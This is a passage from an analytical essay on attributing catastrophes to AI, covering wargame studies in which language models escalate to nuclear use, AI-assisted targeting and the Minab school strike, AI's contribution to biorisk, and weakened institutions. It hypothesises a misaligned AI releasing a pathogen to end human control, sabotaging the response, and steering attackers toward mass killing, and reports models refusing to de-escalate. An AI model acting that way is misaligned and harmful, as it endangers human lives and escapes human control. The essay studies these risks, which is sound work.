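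In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the other country. All-out nuclear strikes were much rarer, and only one of the three was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action and an accident turned it into an all-out strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

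Those two strikes are easy to analyse because the rules are known. Without the accident, neither would have happened on that turn. But an accident could add at most three steps, so neither would have happened if GPT-5.2 had not already chosen to climb almost to the top.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because territory generally went to whichever side took the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game.

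Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got very different results by asking separate questions. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used nuclear weapons 86% of the time in Payne's games. The two models differ, and a single question with no score to win is also a very different test from a long contest that rewards escalation.

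The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes didn't. If a president asks once, is advised to threaten a nuclear strike and does so, the president might not have made the threat without that advice, even though the same question a minute later would have produced different advice. If the threat led to war, investigators who repeated the question afterward might never get the same recommendation.

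### What the simulations leave out

These experiments measure what models choose when they are in charge. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives real conflicts. Panda and Reddie think models may escalate because of their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but give much less space to backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing it, and their private doubts rarely become training data.

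The effect of a tool on human leaders is a different quantity:

P(leaders strike with the tool) − P(the same leaders strike without it)

Payne's 95% doesn't estimate either term, because no human leader took part. Estimating the effect of a model's advice on a war requires knowing how often leaders would have done the same thing anyway, and how often they would follow advice they disagreed with. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises. In half of those, the leaders would have made the threat anyway. In the other half, they follow the advice one time in ten. The advice then adds a nuclear threat in 20% × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1% of crises. The net effect could be smaller, or negative, if the model's advice sometimes stops leaders from making threats they would otherwise have made.

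Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people facing the same choices. A better experiment for this purpose would put human teams through the same crisis, give a random half of them an AI adviser, and compare what the two groups did. The participants still wouldn't fear a real nuclear war, and the experiment would measure an average effect rather than the effect in any one crisis.

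### Less time to decide

AI could contribute to a war without making a mistake. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that leaders' biases tend to favour aggression, and that less time to decide probably strengthens those biases.

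Faster machines could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If analysts need twelve minutes to confirm a launch, leaders have eighteen minutes left. If AI cuts the analysis to four minutes, they have twenty-six. But they could lose this advantage if the enemy also used AI to attack faster. Leaders might therefore have less time if only their side lacked AI, but more time if neither side had it. The but-for test could give opposite results in these two comparisons.

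Payne found that time pressure had a large effect on one model, GPT-5.2. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median highest action was 175 in games without an explicit deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A deadline for winning a game also differs from having a few minutes to find out whether an alarm is real.

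The best evidence that AI speeds up war comes from conventional fighting. The American military's Maven Smart System combines information from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Using it, twenty people in one army unit matched the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The laws of war permit attacks on such targets but don't require them, so armies that find more targets can do far more damage without breaking the law. Shereshevsky leaves open whether there would be less destruction without AI, since an army in a bitter war might still attack as many targets as its staff could find.

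Here AI is a background condition, an example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. Under the but-for test, AI counts as a cause if the same leaders would have chosen peace had events moved more slowly. The proximate-cause test tends to identify whoever gave the last order as the cause, because there is no particular AI error to examine. That result is least convincing when they had too little time to make a real choice.

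### The school in Minab

A real dispute over AI and targeting shows how hard attribution can be even when the event is recent and many witnesses are alive. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, many of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that American military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data.

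Many people suspected that AI was involved in the strike on the Minab school. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, played a major part in choosing targets for the campaign. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered system.

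*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. The school stood inside a military compound that had probably been on such a list for a long time, and analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that one analyst did notice changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database.

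By September the account had changed. Bloomberg reported that a still unpublished internal Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. A newsletter relayed the story under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which mentions only one of these four causes.

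The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they imply different comparisons. If the military had used the same old list without AI, it might well have hit the school anyway. If it had given human analysts several hours to check each target, they might have found the mistake. Albergotti suggests a third comparison, in which AI does more. It could have found the school by examining the images more closely, or even by searching the internet. The strike could therefore have resulted from relying too much on AI in one part of the process and using it too little in another.

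Some sources labeled the strike before this evidence was available. According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about AI. That may be a reasonable statement about who is responsible, but it doesn't establish whether AI made a difference. At the other extreme, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, filed the strike under the title *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (OECD, 2026). An AI system wrote that entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes an AI-enabled system only as "reportedly implicated". A count of AI disasters based on these titles would include cases in which AI's role is only suspected.

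### Threats to a rival's deterrent

A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to fear one. Many states therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. AI that searched satellite images and other sensor data quickly enough could make those weapons harder to hide.

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 60% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 20 survive, enough to make an attack look suicidal. If better sensors raise the chance to 98%, only one survives on average. Neither side wanted a war the year before, but the attacker may now be tempted to strike, and the state that owns the launchers may be tempted to use them before it loses them.

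The frightened side might instead automate its retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne's summary of their earlier experiments, automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. But an automated system could launch after a false alarm. A war that began this way would have depended on AI both in the sensors that frightened one side and in the system that launched its missiles.

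Even if the sensors don't work, a state that wrongly believes its rival can find all its launchers may attack out of fear. Nobody would have this fear in a world without AI, so AI passes the but-for test in that comparison. In a world where AI exists but the rival never built the sensors, the state might still hold the same false belief and attack. To prevent this war, the rival would have to convince the state that its launchers were safe, because leaving the sensors unbuilt would not be enough.

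The result of the proximate-cause test depends on whether the attacking state's fear is justified. If its launchers really are exposed, its leaders make a deliberate and informed choice to attack, so they are the proximate cause under the test. If they are mistaken, their choice is less informed, as it would be after a false warning. But the sensors' builders could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, since frightening a rival may be part of the sensors' purpose.

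There is little evidence about how leaders would react. Two of the three all-out strikes in Payne's simulation came in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other was an accident. These results are a reason to study the situation with human players, but two strikes by models can't show how likely a government would be to attack.

### A race for AI

In the last route, states go to war over AI. One state thinks its rival will soon have AI powerful enough to give it a permanent advantage. It bombs the rival's data centres while it still can, the rival retaliates, and the fighting becomes nuclear. No AI system gives a warning, chooses a target or makes a mistake in this scenario.

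Such a war might rest on a mistaken belief about AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI is a technology with many uses, like electricity or the railway, and that its importance doesn't lie in the advantages states hope to win by dominating it first. But leaders act on what they believe, so being wrong would not necessarily stop them.

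Payne's models often reasoned that they had to act before the balance of power changed, and they did so in every game about a rising power and a declining one. But they were told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the result mostly shows that they used this information.

AI passes the but-for test if the two states would otherwise have stayed at peace, but long-standing rivals might have fought over territory or another technology instead. The proximate-cause test gives a clearer answer. Leaders who knowingly start a war to keep their lead in AI have caused it, just as leaders who invade a neighbour for its oil have caused that war. A forecaster asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI" would probably leave this war out. By Ord's measure, the race for AI would still be a risk factor if ending the race made war less likely.

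Better warning tools would not help prevent this kind of war, and more reliable AI might be more worth fighting over. Agreements that assured each side it would not be left defenceless would be more useful.

### Railway timetables and the First World War

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison with railway timetables draws on a long argument among historians about whether a technology caused a war that people chose. One of them, A. J. P. Taylor, claimed that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line that Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. In *War by Timetable*, Taylor argued that a flaw in the great powers' plans for moving their armies by train, especially Germany's, made war unavoidable once mobilisation began.

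Critics point to avoidable decisions. The National Interest's *The Great War* blames a series of bad judgments, including Germany's support for Austria's ultimatum to Serbia and Russia's premature order to mobilize its whole army. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work (2017) includes the argument that Russian and French leaders acted deceptively, and that their deception showed they knew the risks. If that is right, the proximate-cause test identifies the leaders as the cause, because they made informed choices.

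Anyone defending Taylor's claim would first have to show that slower transport would probably have kept the peace. The timetables alone can't have been enough to cause the war, because the great powers had similar railway plans during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, which did not lead to a general war. The railways might still have made war more likely in each crisis, just as turning the dial made Lewis's bomb more likely to explode. But one war and a few crises are far too little evidence to calculate by how much.

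Cases of leaders who tried to stop and could not would support Taylor's argument. On August 1, 1914, the German emperor, hoping that Britain and France would stay out of the war, asked his army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that the plan could not be changed. This looks like strong evidence for Taylor, because a ruler wanted a smaller war and the timetable stood in the way. But a general from the army's railway staff later wrote a book arguing that the change was possible. If the general was right, Moltke's mistaken belief about the trains stopped the emperor.

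The plan was also a separate factor from the railways. German officers had decided years earlier that if war came, they would attack France quickly, through Belgium. The same trains could have carried the army to defensive positions along the border to wait there while diplomats talked. If a different plan using the same trains would have kept the peace, the choice of plan explains the disaster better than the railways do, even though the railways made it possible.

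Investigators of a nuclear war could look for the same kinds of evidence. They might find that a president asked for an hour to check an AI warning and that an officer replied there was no time. They would then have to establish whether the officer was right. If so, they would need to know whether the AI systems had made waiting impossible, or whether the government had decided years before, in peacetime, to launch its missiles before an enemy's could land.

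## A pandemic that AI helped to start

In the pandemic case, a chatbot helps a small group make and release a pathogen. The same pathogen could cause the same pandemic without AI's help, or with AI in a different role. The table below compares cases that have the same outcome and differ only in what AI does.

| Version | What AI does | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without AI | Nothing | Biorisk |
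| Pandemic case | A chatbot helps human attackers | Biorisk or AI misuse |
| Laboratory leak | Researchers use an AI tool to design a virus for legitimate work, and it escapes | Biorisk or laboratory accident |
| Takeover with a pathogen | A misaligned AI system releases the pathogen to end human control | AI takeover |

Biorisk is the general name for the danger of large-scale harm from viruses, bacteria and other biological agents, however it starts.

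### One virus, four histories

The final mechanism, the last process in the causal chain, is the same in every version. An infection spreads from person to person and kills. Doctors would see the same symptoms and record the same cause of death. A genome unlike anything in nature might suggest the use of a design tool, but it would not show whether a vaccine researcher, a murderer or an AI system had used it.

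The differences lie earlier, in chat logs, laboratory records and the attackers' messages, if any of these survive. Investigators can fail to settle the origin of an outbreak even when civilization is intact. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists the "Russian flu" of 1977 as only potentially an accidental release, almost half a century after it spread.

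A health ministry fighting the outbreak can mostly ignore its origin, because the same vaccine works whoever released the virus. (The takeover is a partial exception, since the AI system might also sabotage the response.) But anyone trying to prevent the next pandemic needs to know the origin. A chatbot that refused dangerous questions might have stopped the attackers in the pandemic case but would not have prevented the leak.

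The leak is the hardest version to label. The design tool works as intended and the laboratory's containment fails, so the leak isn't an AI accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Nobody has misused the tool either. A list of AI risks that covers only misuse and accidents might therefore leave this pandemic out, even if the researchers could not have designed the virus without AI.

Tools of this kind already predict protein structures and design new molecules. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that some developers withhold details of their tools, partly to prevent misuse. The institute tested whether general-purpose AI agents could rebuild such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding one tool may make little difference, and that tool could fail the but-for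 test even if a laboratory used it.

Laboratories could also leak pathogens before anyone had such tools. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) started from an estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. It doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The result combines accidents and attacks, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from people who want to cause harm.

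Intentions can be hard to establish even while everyone involved is alive. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists from using its models in ways that "could support" weapons development. If a virus escaped from a laboratory like theirs, people would call the escape an accident or misuse depending on what the scientists had meant to do with the virus, although the AI might have given the same answers in both cases.

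Misuse and takeover can also be hard to tell apart. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. Suppose a group asks a misaligned agent to help attack one city, and the agent steers them towards something that kills billions. The attackers meant to commit murder, but the agent turned the attack into an existential catastrophe.

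Developers usually assess biological risks and alignment risks separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gives separate judgments on chemical and biological risks and on alignment risks. A misaligned model that made a pathogen would belong in both categories, because it would need biological ability as well as a harmful goal.

### The 2025 forecasts

The best-known estimate of how much AI adds to biorisk comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise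 in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The participants then considered thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting failed experiments. On the assumption that AI could do this, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

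Suppose that AI passes the test and such an epidemic then happens. The formula for the probability of causation gives

(1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%

so there would be an 80% chance that the epidemic would not have happened without this AI capability. If AI also prevents some epidemics, the true figure could be higher. But the calculation treats the two forecasts as the risk with the capability and the risk without it, which isn't quite what the experts estimated.

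The 0.3% is their overall forecast, so it includes the chance that AI would pass the test. If they gave this a 10% chance of happening in time, their forecast for a world where AI failed would be about 0.17%, because 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The probability of causation would then be 89%. Medians don't have to combine exactly like this, but the correction goes in this direction. The 0.3% also includes any help that attackers could get from weaker AI, so it isn't the risk in a world without AI.

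A second problem, in the opposite direction, is that the experts estimated the risk they would expect on learning that AI had passed the test, which may differ from the risk the capability itself would cause. An early pass would suggest that AI was improving quickly in general, bringing better design tools and perhaps a less stable world. If some of the rise to 1.5% reflects those other changes, removing the troubleshooting ability would prevent fewer than 80% of the epidemics.

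Most participants had expected that AI wouldn't match the top team on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, o3 also outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

If the forecasts were right, the risk should now be about 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the outcome was defined slightly more broadly to include outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars. Perhaps this group was less worried to begin with, or perhaps a test seems less important once AI has passed it and no epidemic has followed. In either case,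 the 80% would be a poor guide to the cause of an epidemic in 2028.

Experts in the 2025 study also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. This fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

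Checks on orders would also stop some attackers who never used AI, so comparing the remaining 0.4% with the original 0.3% would understate AI's contribution. Suppose the checks alone would halve the original risk to 0.15%. AI would then account for 0.25 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, which is more than half.

### From test results to epidemics

AI companies test whether their models can help people with biology, but a test score doesn't show how many more epidemics to expect. Righetti built a simple model to connect the two. It covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people acting without a state or terrorist organization behind them, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

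- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also manage it in the real world without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the chance of an epidemic each year, and all six give the expected number of deaths. Righetti estimated them from past terrorist plots, natural epidemics, interviews and the 2025 forecasting study.

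Test results mainly change the estimated share of people who could do the laboratory work. In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises this share among science graduates from about 1% to 11% in a trial, and judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Before any new safeguards, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

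The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to attempt an attack than the trained biologists who already had it. Righetti also assumes that AI would encourage more people to try by improving their chance of success. That effect would not show up in a laboratory trial, where everyone has agreed to take part.

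Righetti's figures imply a probability of causation of about 85%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower risks, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, which imply 83%. These results are close to the earlier 80%, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Righetti helped write the 2025 study and used its data, and the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning.

The close agreement also has a mathematical explanation. If an attack were ten times less likely to become an epidemic than Righetti assumes, the risks with and without AI would both be ten times lower, and the probability of causation would stay the same. People can therefore disagree widely about the size of the danger and still agree about AI's share of it, so their agreement isn't evidence that the danger is large.

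The model also shows why AI's contribution can depend on factors unrelated to AI. If science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead their willingness to attack rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. More than half of the increase from the original 2,000 therefore requires both changes. A violent online movement could supply the willingness and AI the ability, and removing either one would prevent those deaths.

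Righetti's estimates have wide ranges. The 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on such methods, calls checking these estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved problem. No epidemic of this kind has happened, so there are no outcomes to check them against.

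The model leaves out two of the four versions of the pandemic, laboratory leaks and AI takeover. Righetti's list of possible scenarios includes laboratory leaks, but it omits takeover because every actor on the list is human.

### How much AI helps beginners

Righetti was also a senior author of the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the leading chatbots and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

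Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

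An effect of 1.4 times means, by the usual formula, that about 30% of the AI-assisted successes would not have happened without AI. The figure is 62% at the top of the range, while at the bottom AI lowers a beginner's chances of success. The trial therefore rules out very large effects for those models, but is consistent with AI having caused anywhere from none to most of the AI-assisted successes.

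The result surprised the forecasters. The median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues had predicted a 27% success rate with chatbots and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%. After learning the result, the median forecaster lowered the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. So they expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, since making a virus is only one of the things an attacker has to do.

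AI can help beginners much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A trial that recruits only beginners would not detect this difference.

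The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, although the forecasters expected only a small change, with a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

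Developers already treat their newest models as more dangerous. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest flagship model highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. Neither finding comes from a large laboratory trial with beginners.

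A model's safeguards also affect what attackers can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. If attackers had used Mythos, investigators could ask whether the attack would have failed with Fable, which is a much narrower question than whether it would have failed without AI.

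The AI company Reflection used a different baseline in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared beginners using its Beam model with beginners using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The beginners with Beam wrote lower-scoring plans, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a much larger trial of this design would measure only Beam's marginal risk over Kimi K3.

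### Could half of AI risk be biorisk?

People who warn about AI often use an engineered pandemic as their main example, so some of what they count as AI risk may also be biorisk. One informal calculation suggests the share is about half. At one point, the Metaculus forecasts for the different causes of a global catastrophe added up to 132%, with 27% for biology. If the excess over 100% comes from overlap, and half of the biology figure also belongs to AI, then biology makes up almost half of the AI figure. But the excess could have other explanations, such as different people answering different questions, and the half of the biology figure assigned to AI is a guess.

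Some people think the overlap is nearly complete, at least for the next few decades. They argue that an AI system trying to kill everyone would have few workable methods other than biotechnology, which already exists. Nuclear weapons require the cooperation of leaders and officers, who might refuse a strange order, and more exotic weapons may be many decades away.

Others, including some who work on biorisk, doubt that any disease could kill everyone while people were trying to stop it. They also argue that a capable AI system could switch to another method if people stopped the disease.

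The two sides disagree about biology, but they also measure different things. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a pathogen is the final mechanism in half of those cases, or 5 percentage points. Suppose also that in 4 of those 5 points, a misaligned AI system would have used another method if it could not use a pathogen. Perfect defences against pathogens would then reduce the total risk by only 1 point. Biology's share of AI risk is 50% if we count final mechanisms, but 10% if we count the risk those defences would prevent.

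Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If the pandemic figure covers every engineered pandemic, including those that AI starts or assists, then such pandemics can make up at most a third of AI risk. This limit doesn't apply if Ord counted pandemics released by a misaligned AI system only under AI.

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in a forecasting tournament generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe and extinction than biorisk experts did. In an older survey, cited in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, respondents put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100 at 10%, and the chance of one causing extinction at 2%. These estimates imply that most pandemics that deadly would leave survivors.

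The studies of AI-assisted attackers concern far smaller disasters. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, so a forecast of such epidemics can't be used directly as a forecast of extinction. Suppose human attackers with AI have a 20% chance of starting such an epidemic this century, and one in a thousand of these epidemics becomes an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that a misaligned AI system has a 1% chance of starting one, but keeps attacking the survivors, so that one in five becomes existential. The human attackers are then twenty times as likely to start an epidemic, but they contribute 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, compared with 0.2 points from the misaligned system.

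## Institutions that AI weakened

AI helps start the disaster in the war and pandemic cases. In the institutions case, the disaster starts with bad harvests unrelated to AI, but AI has weakened the services that would once have contained it. AI's role is harder to judge here because its contribution is a missing safeguard, and thousands of separate decisions led to that loss.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

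In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk, the more familiar kind, is the danger that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes extinction or a decline that humanity can't recover from. Accumulative risk is the danger that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

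Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Four kinds of damage build up alongside one another:

- Fake media and personalized propaganda spread until rational public debate is almost impossible.
- Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
- Governments watch people so closely that many stop saying what they think.
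- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments have too many problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

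In this story AI both weakens society and triggers the collapse, so it would count as a cause even if the weakening made no difference. A cleaner test would replace the cyberattack with a solar storm that knocks out the same grids. If the world of 2040 would collapse after the storm but the world of 2020 would have recovered, the weakening made the difference.

Kasirzadeh supports the scenario with systems analysis, the study of how a change in one part of a network affects the rest. In this analysis, a decisive catastrophe has a single source that reaches almost everything and grows stronger as it spreads. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each affecting only some parts of the economy, politics or the military, and their combined effects reduce society's ability to correct itself.

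This analysis gives good reason to think that minor harms can add up to a major one. Power grids and financial markets have already had failures that spread this way. But the analysis doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is, or how much damage society can take before it becomes fragile. Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research and calls for simulations to test the idea.

Here too, the weakest step is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic showed how quickly a crisis can spread through those connections, but it is much weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since the same connections can also bring help.

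Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens resisting surveillance, but only as a reason for governments to increase it. Jedlička points out that people have often organized against new technology, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, and stronger protection for workers might help the European Union absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere. But Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to be peaceful, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. If that conflict weakened institutions, they would have been stronger in a world without AI, even though no AI system had damaged them.

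### Power and information

One link that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe between AI and weaker institutions is the growing power of technology companies over governments. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The dispute ended in an agreement, so it is much stronger evidence that companies can pressure a government than that they can stop it from governing.

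Companies can also extend a government's power over its citizens. By 2021, Amazon's Ring doorbell business had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that such partnerships can make surveillance seem legitimate even when it would be outside the law if the state ran it directly.

Convincing fakes add to the divisions that social media algorithms cause. They create a problem known as the liar's dividend, where people dismiss true evidence by claiming it is fake. A government might then publish accurate figures on food stocks and still fail to stop panic buying, because too few people believe them.

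### Did the harvests or the weakening cause the collapse?

Suppose a shock such as a run of failed harvests has a 10% chance of happening in any decade. If institutions are sound, 2% of these shocks lead to permanent collapse. If institutions are weak, 12% do. The risk of collapse per decade is then:

- with sound institutions, 10% × 2% = 0.2%;
- with weakened institutions, 10% × 12% = 1.2%.

The weakening adds one percentage point to the risk of collapse without making any shock more likely, and it keeps adding risk for as long as it lasts. Over a century, the chance of collapse is about 2% with sound institutions and 11% with weakened ones.

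Now suppose a collapse has happened. Out of 10,000 possible decades, 1,000 contain a shock. Of those, 120 end in collapse if institutions are weakened and 20 if they are sound. If the weakening never prevents a collapse, 100 of the 120 collapses would not have happened without it, so the weakening's probability of causation is 83%. The shock was necessary in all 120, because no collapse in this example happens without one.

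In those 100 decades, the shock and the weakening were both necessary. As Hesslow argued, which of them people call the cause depends on the comparison they make. People who compare such a decade with one of good harvests would name the harvests, while people who compare it with the bad harvests that earlier governments handled would name the institutions. An inquiry into how to prevent another collapse would probably make the second comparison, since governments can't control the weather. But if institutions stayed weak for long enough, people might come to see the weakness as normal and blame the weather instead.

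Hart and Honoré's principle also suggests treating the weakened institutions as the cause, because an ordinary bad harvest, like the breeze that spreads the smoker's fire, does not break the causal link. A volcanic eruption that ruined harvests worldwide would be more like an extraordinary coincidence, which can break it.

The 83% is the probability that the weakening made the difference, and AI may have caused only part of the weakening. Suppose tight budgets alone would have raised the chance of collapse after a shock from 2% to 8%. The risk without AI would then be 0.8% per decade, and the probability that AI made the difference would be (1.2 − 0.8)/1.2, or 33%. AI might also prevent some shocks. If better crop forecasts halved the chance of a food crisis to 5%, the risk with weakened institutions would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, which is still three times the original 0.2%.

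### Removing a protection

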